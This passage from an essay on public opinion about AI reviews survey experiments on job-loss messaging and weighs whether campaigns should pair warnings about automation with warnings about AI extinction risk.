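- The balanced statement said the future was uncertain and promised to do both.

The table shows the differences from the control group, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
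|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |
| Expects to lose own job to technology | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. The pessimistic statement increased support for intervention but did not significantly change willingness to sign. Only the optimistic and balanced statements clearly reduced mobilisation, although the paper's subtitle attributes that effect to politicising AI in general. Only about 3% of the sample went on to sign a petition on Change.org.

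The pessimistic statement therefore increased support for policy without detectably increasing people's fear of losing their own jobs. If anything, the statements made people slightly more optimistic about their own prospects. More people mentioned job losses after reading the pessimistic statement, but they may just have been repeating its argument. The survey asked about AI's effect on jobs in general only before people read the statements, so it cannot show whether fear of job losses across society rose.

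The effects on policy views may also fade. Battiston and colleagues followed up with 2,991 people about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. But if each group had about 750 people, the follow-up had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect half the original size.

### What might a joint warning do to fear?

All of the statements in that experiment were about the economy, and each Seismic message had a single theme. So neither study shows what happens when a campaign presents both dangers together.

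Like the executives who predict both dangers, a joint campaign could raise each fear directly, without either fear affecting the other. Or it could create a new link between the fears by teaching people to connect the two dangers. Suppose a campaigner persuades a payroll clerk that the race to automate her job will also produce machines that nobody can control. Each new round of layoffs may then seem to her like a step towards catastrophe.

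An experiment could distinguish between these effects. One group would read a warning about jobs and a separate warning about extinction. Another would read the same warnings plus an argument that one danger leads to the other. A week later, both groups would read news of layoffs caused by AI. If fear of catastrophe rose more in the second group, the argument probably linked the two fears.

Some people may already connect the two dangers. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and grouped them by attitude. Trippenbach and colleagues describe one group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", as keen users of AI who are acutely worried about their jobs. In focus groups, its members talked about AI's effect on the economy as part of a wider loss of control. However, they may have meant control over their own lives rather than human control over AI.

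Another group, the "World Guardians", felt their own jobs were less vulnerable but worried about AI making decisions in war and politics. This worry is unlikely to have come from fear of losing their jobs.

### Should campaigns join the two warnings?

Supporters of a joint campaign think that the threat to jobs helps people engage with a danger that otherwise seems remote. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people worried about their jobs or children could push politicians to introduce safety tests, independent audits, legal liability for AI companies and similar measures, which would also help prevent a catastrophe. They compare this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

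The two problems may also have the same cause. Fortune (2026) quotes Tristan Harris, a campaigner and former Google ethicist, as saying that competition to build AGI pushes companies to take shortcuts on safety and to ignore how many jobs they disrupt. If he is right, slowing the race could reduce both dangers, and a campaign that joined the two warnings would describe the problem accurately.

The main objection to joining the warnings is that most policies address only one of the dangers. Retraining could help a payroll clerk find work but would not stop an AI agent from attacking a power station. A safety test might prevent the attack but would not save the clerk's job, and could even make her easier to replace, because employers will trust safer AI with more work. Slowing AI development is one of the few policies that would plausibly help with both.

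Trippenbach and colleagues accept that their plan could stall. Politicians might respond to public pressure with age limits for chatbots, which could calm people without making a catastrophe less likely.

Battiston and colleagues' results suggest that public demand for action is not very specific. All three political statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar amounts. Safety campaigners might be able to direct such a vague demand towards the rules they want, but other groups might also be able to direct it towards their own proposals.

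Safety advocates also disagree about what to ask for. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a debate over whether to persuade AI developers to stop making their systems more capable or to keep the most responsible developers ahead. Workers who fear for their jobs are more natural allies for the first strategy, because a payroll clerk gains little if the company that automates her job is the most responsible one.

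A campaign that joins the two warnings also risks its credibility, because people who see its job forecast fail may dismiss its warning about extinction. Steinhauser took this risk when he called job losses imminent. Campaigners can reduce the risk by not giving a date, but the warning will then seem less urgent. However, a campaign that warns only about extinction has little chance to build credibility, because people can check few of its forecasts before it is too late.

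### Do the warnings explain public hostility to AI?

Some people in the industry blame "doomer" talk for turning the public against AI, and both Huang and Altman have complained about such talk.

The timing gives this explanation only limited support. In late 2024, 66% of Battiston and colleagues' control group already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. That was before Amodei's widely reported forecast of May 2025, although other executives had made similar predictions by then.

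The Seismic results are a bigger problem for anyone who blames extinction warnings in particular. If those warnings were the least persuasive messages in October 2025, they probably had not caused most of the public's hostility by then. They may have contributed more since September 2026.

People can also turn against AI without hearing any prediction about it. A worker may have watched her employer replace her colleagues, or a family's electricity bill may have risen after a data centre opened nearby. They would still have reasons to be hostile if executives stopped talking about extinction.
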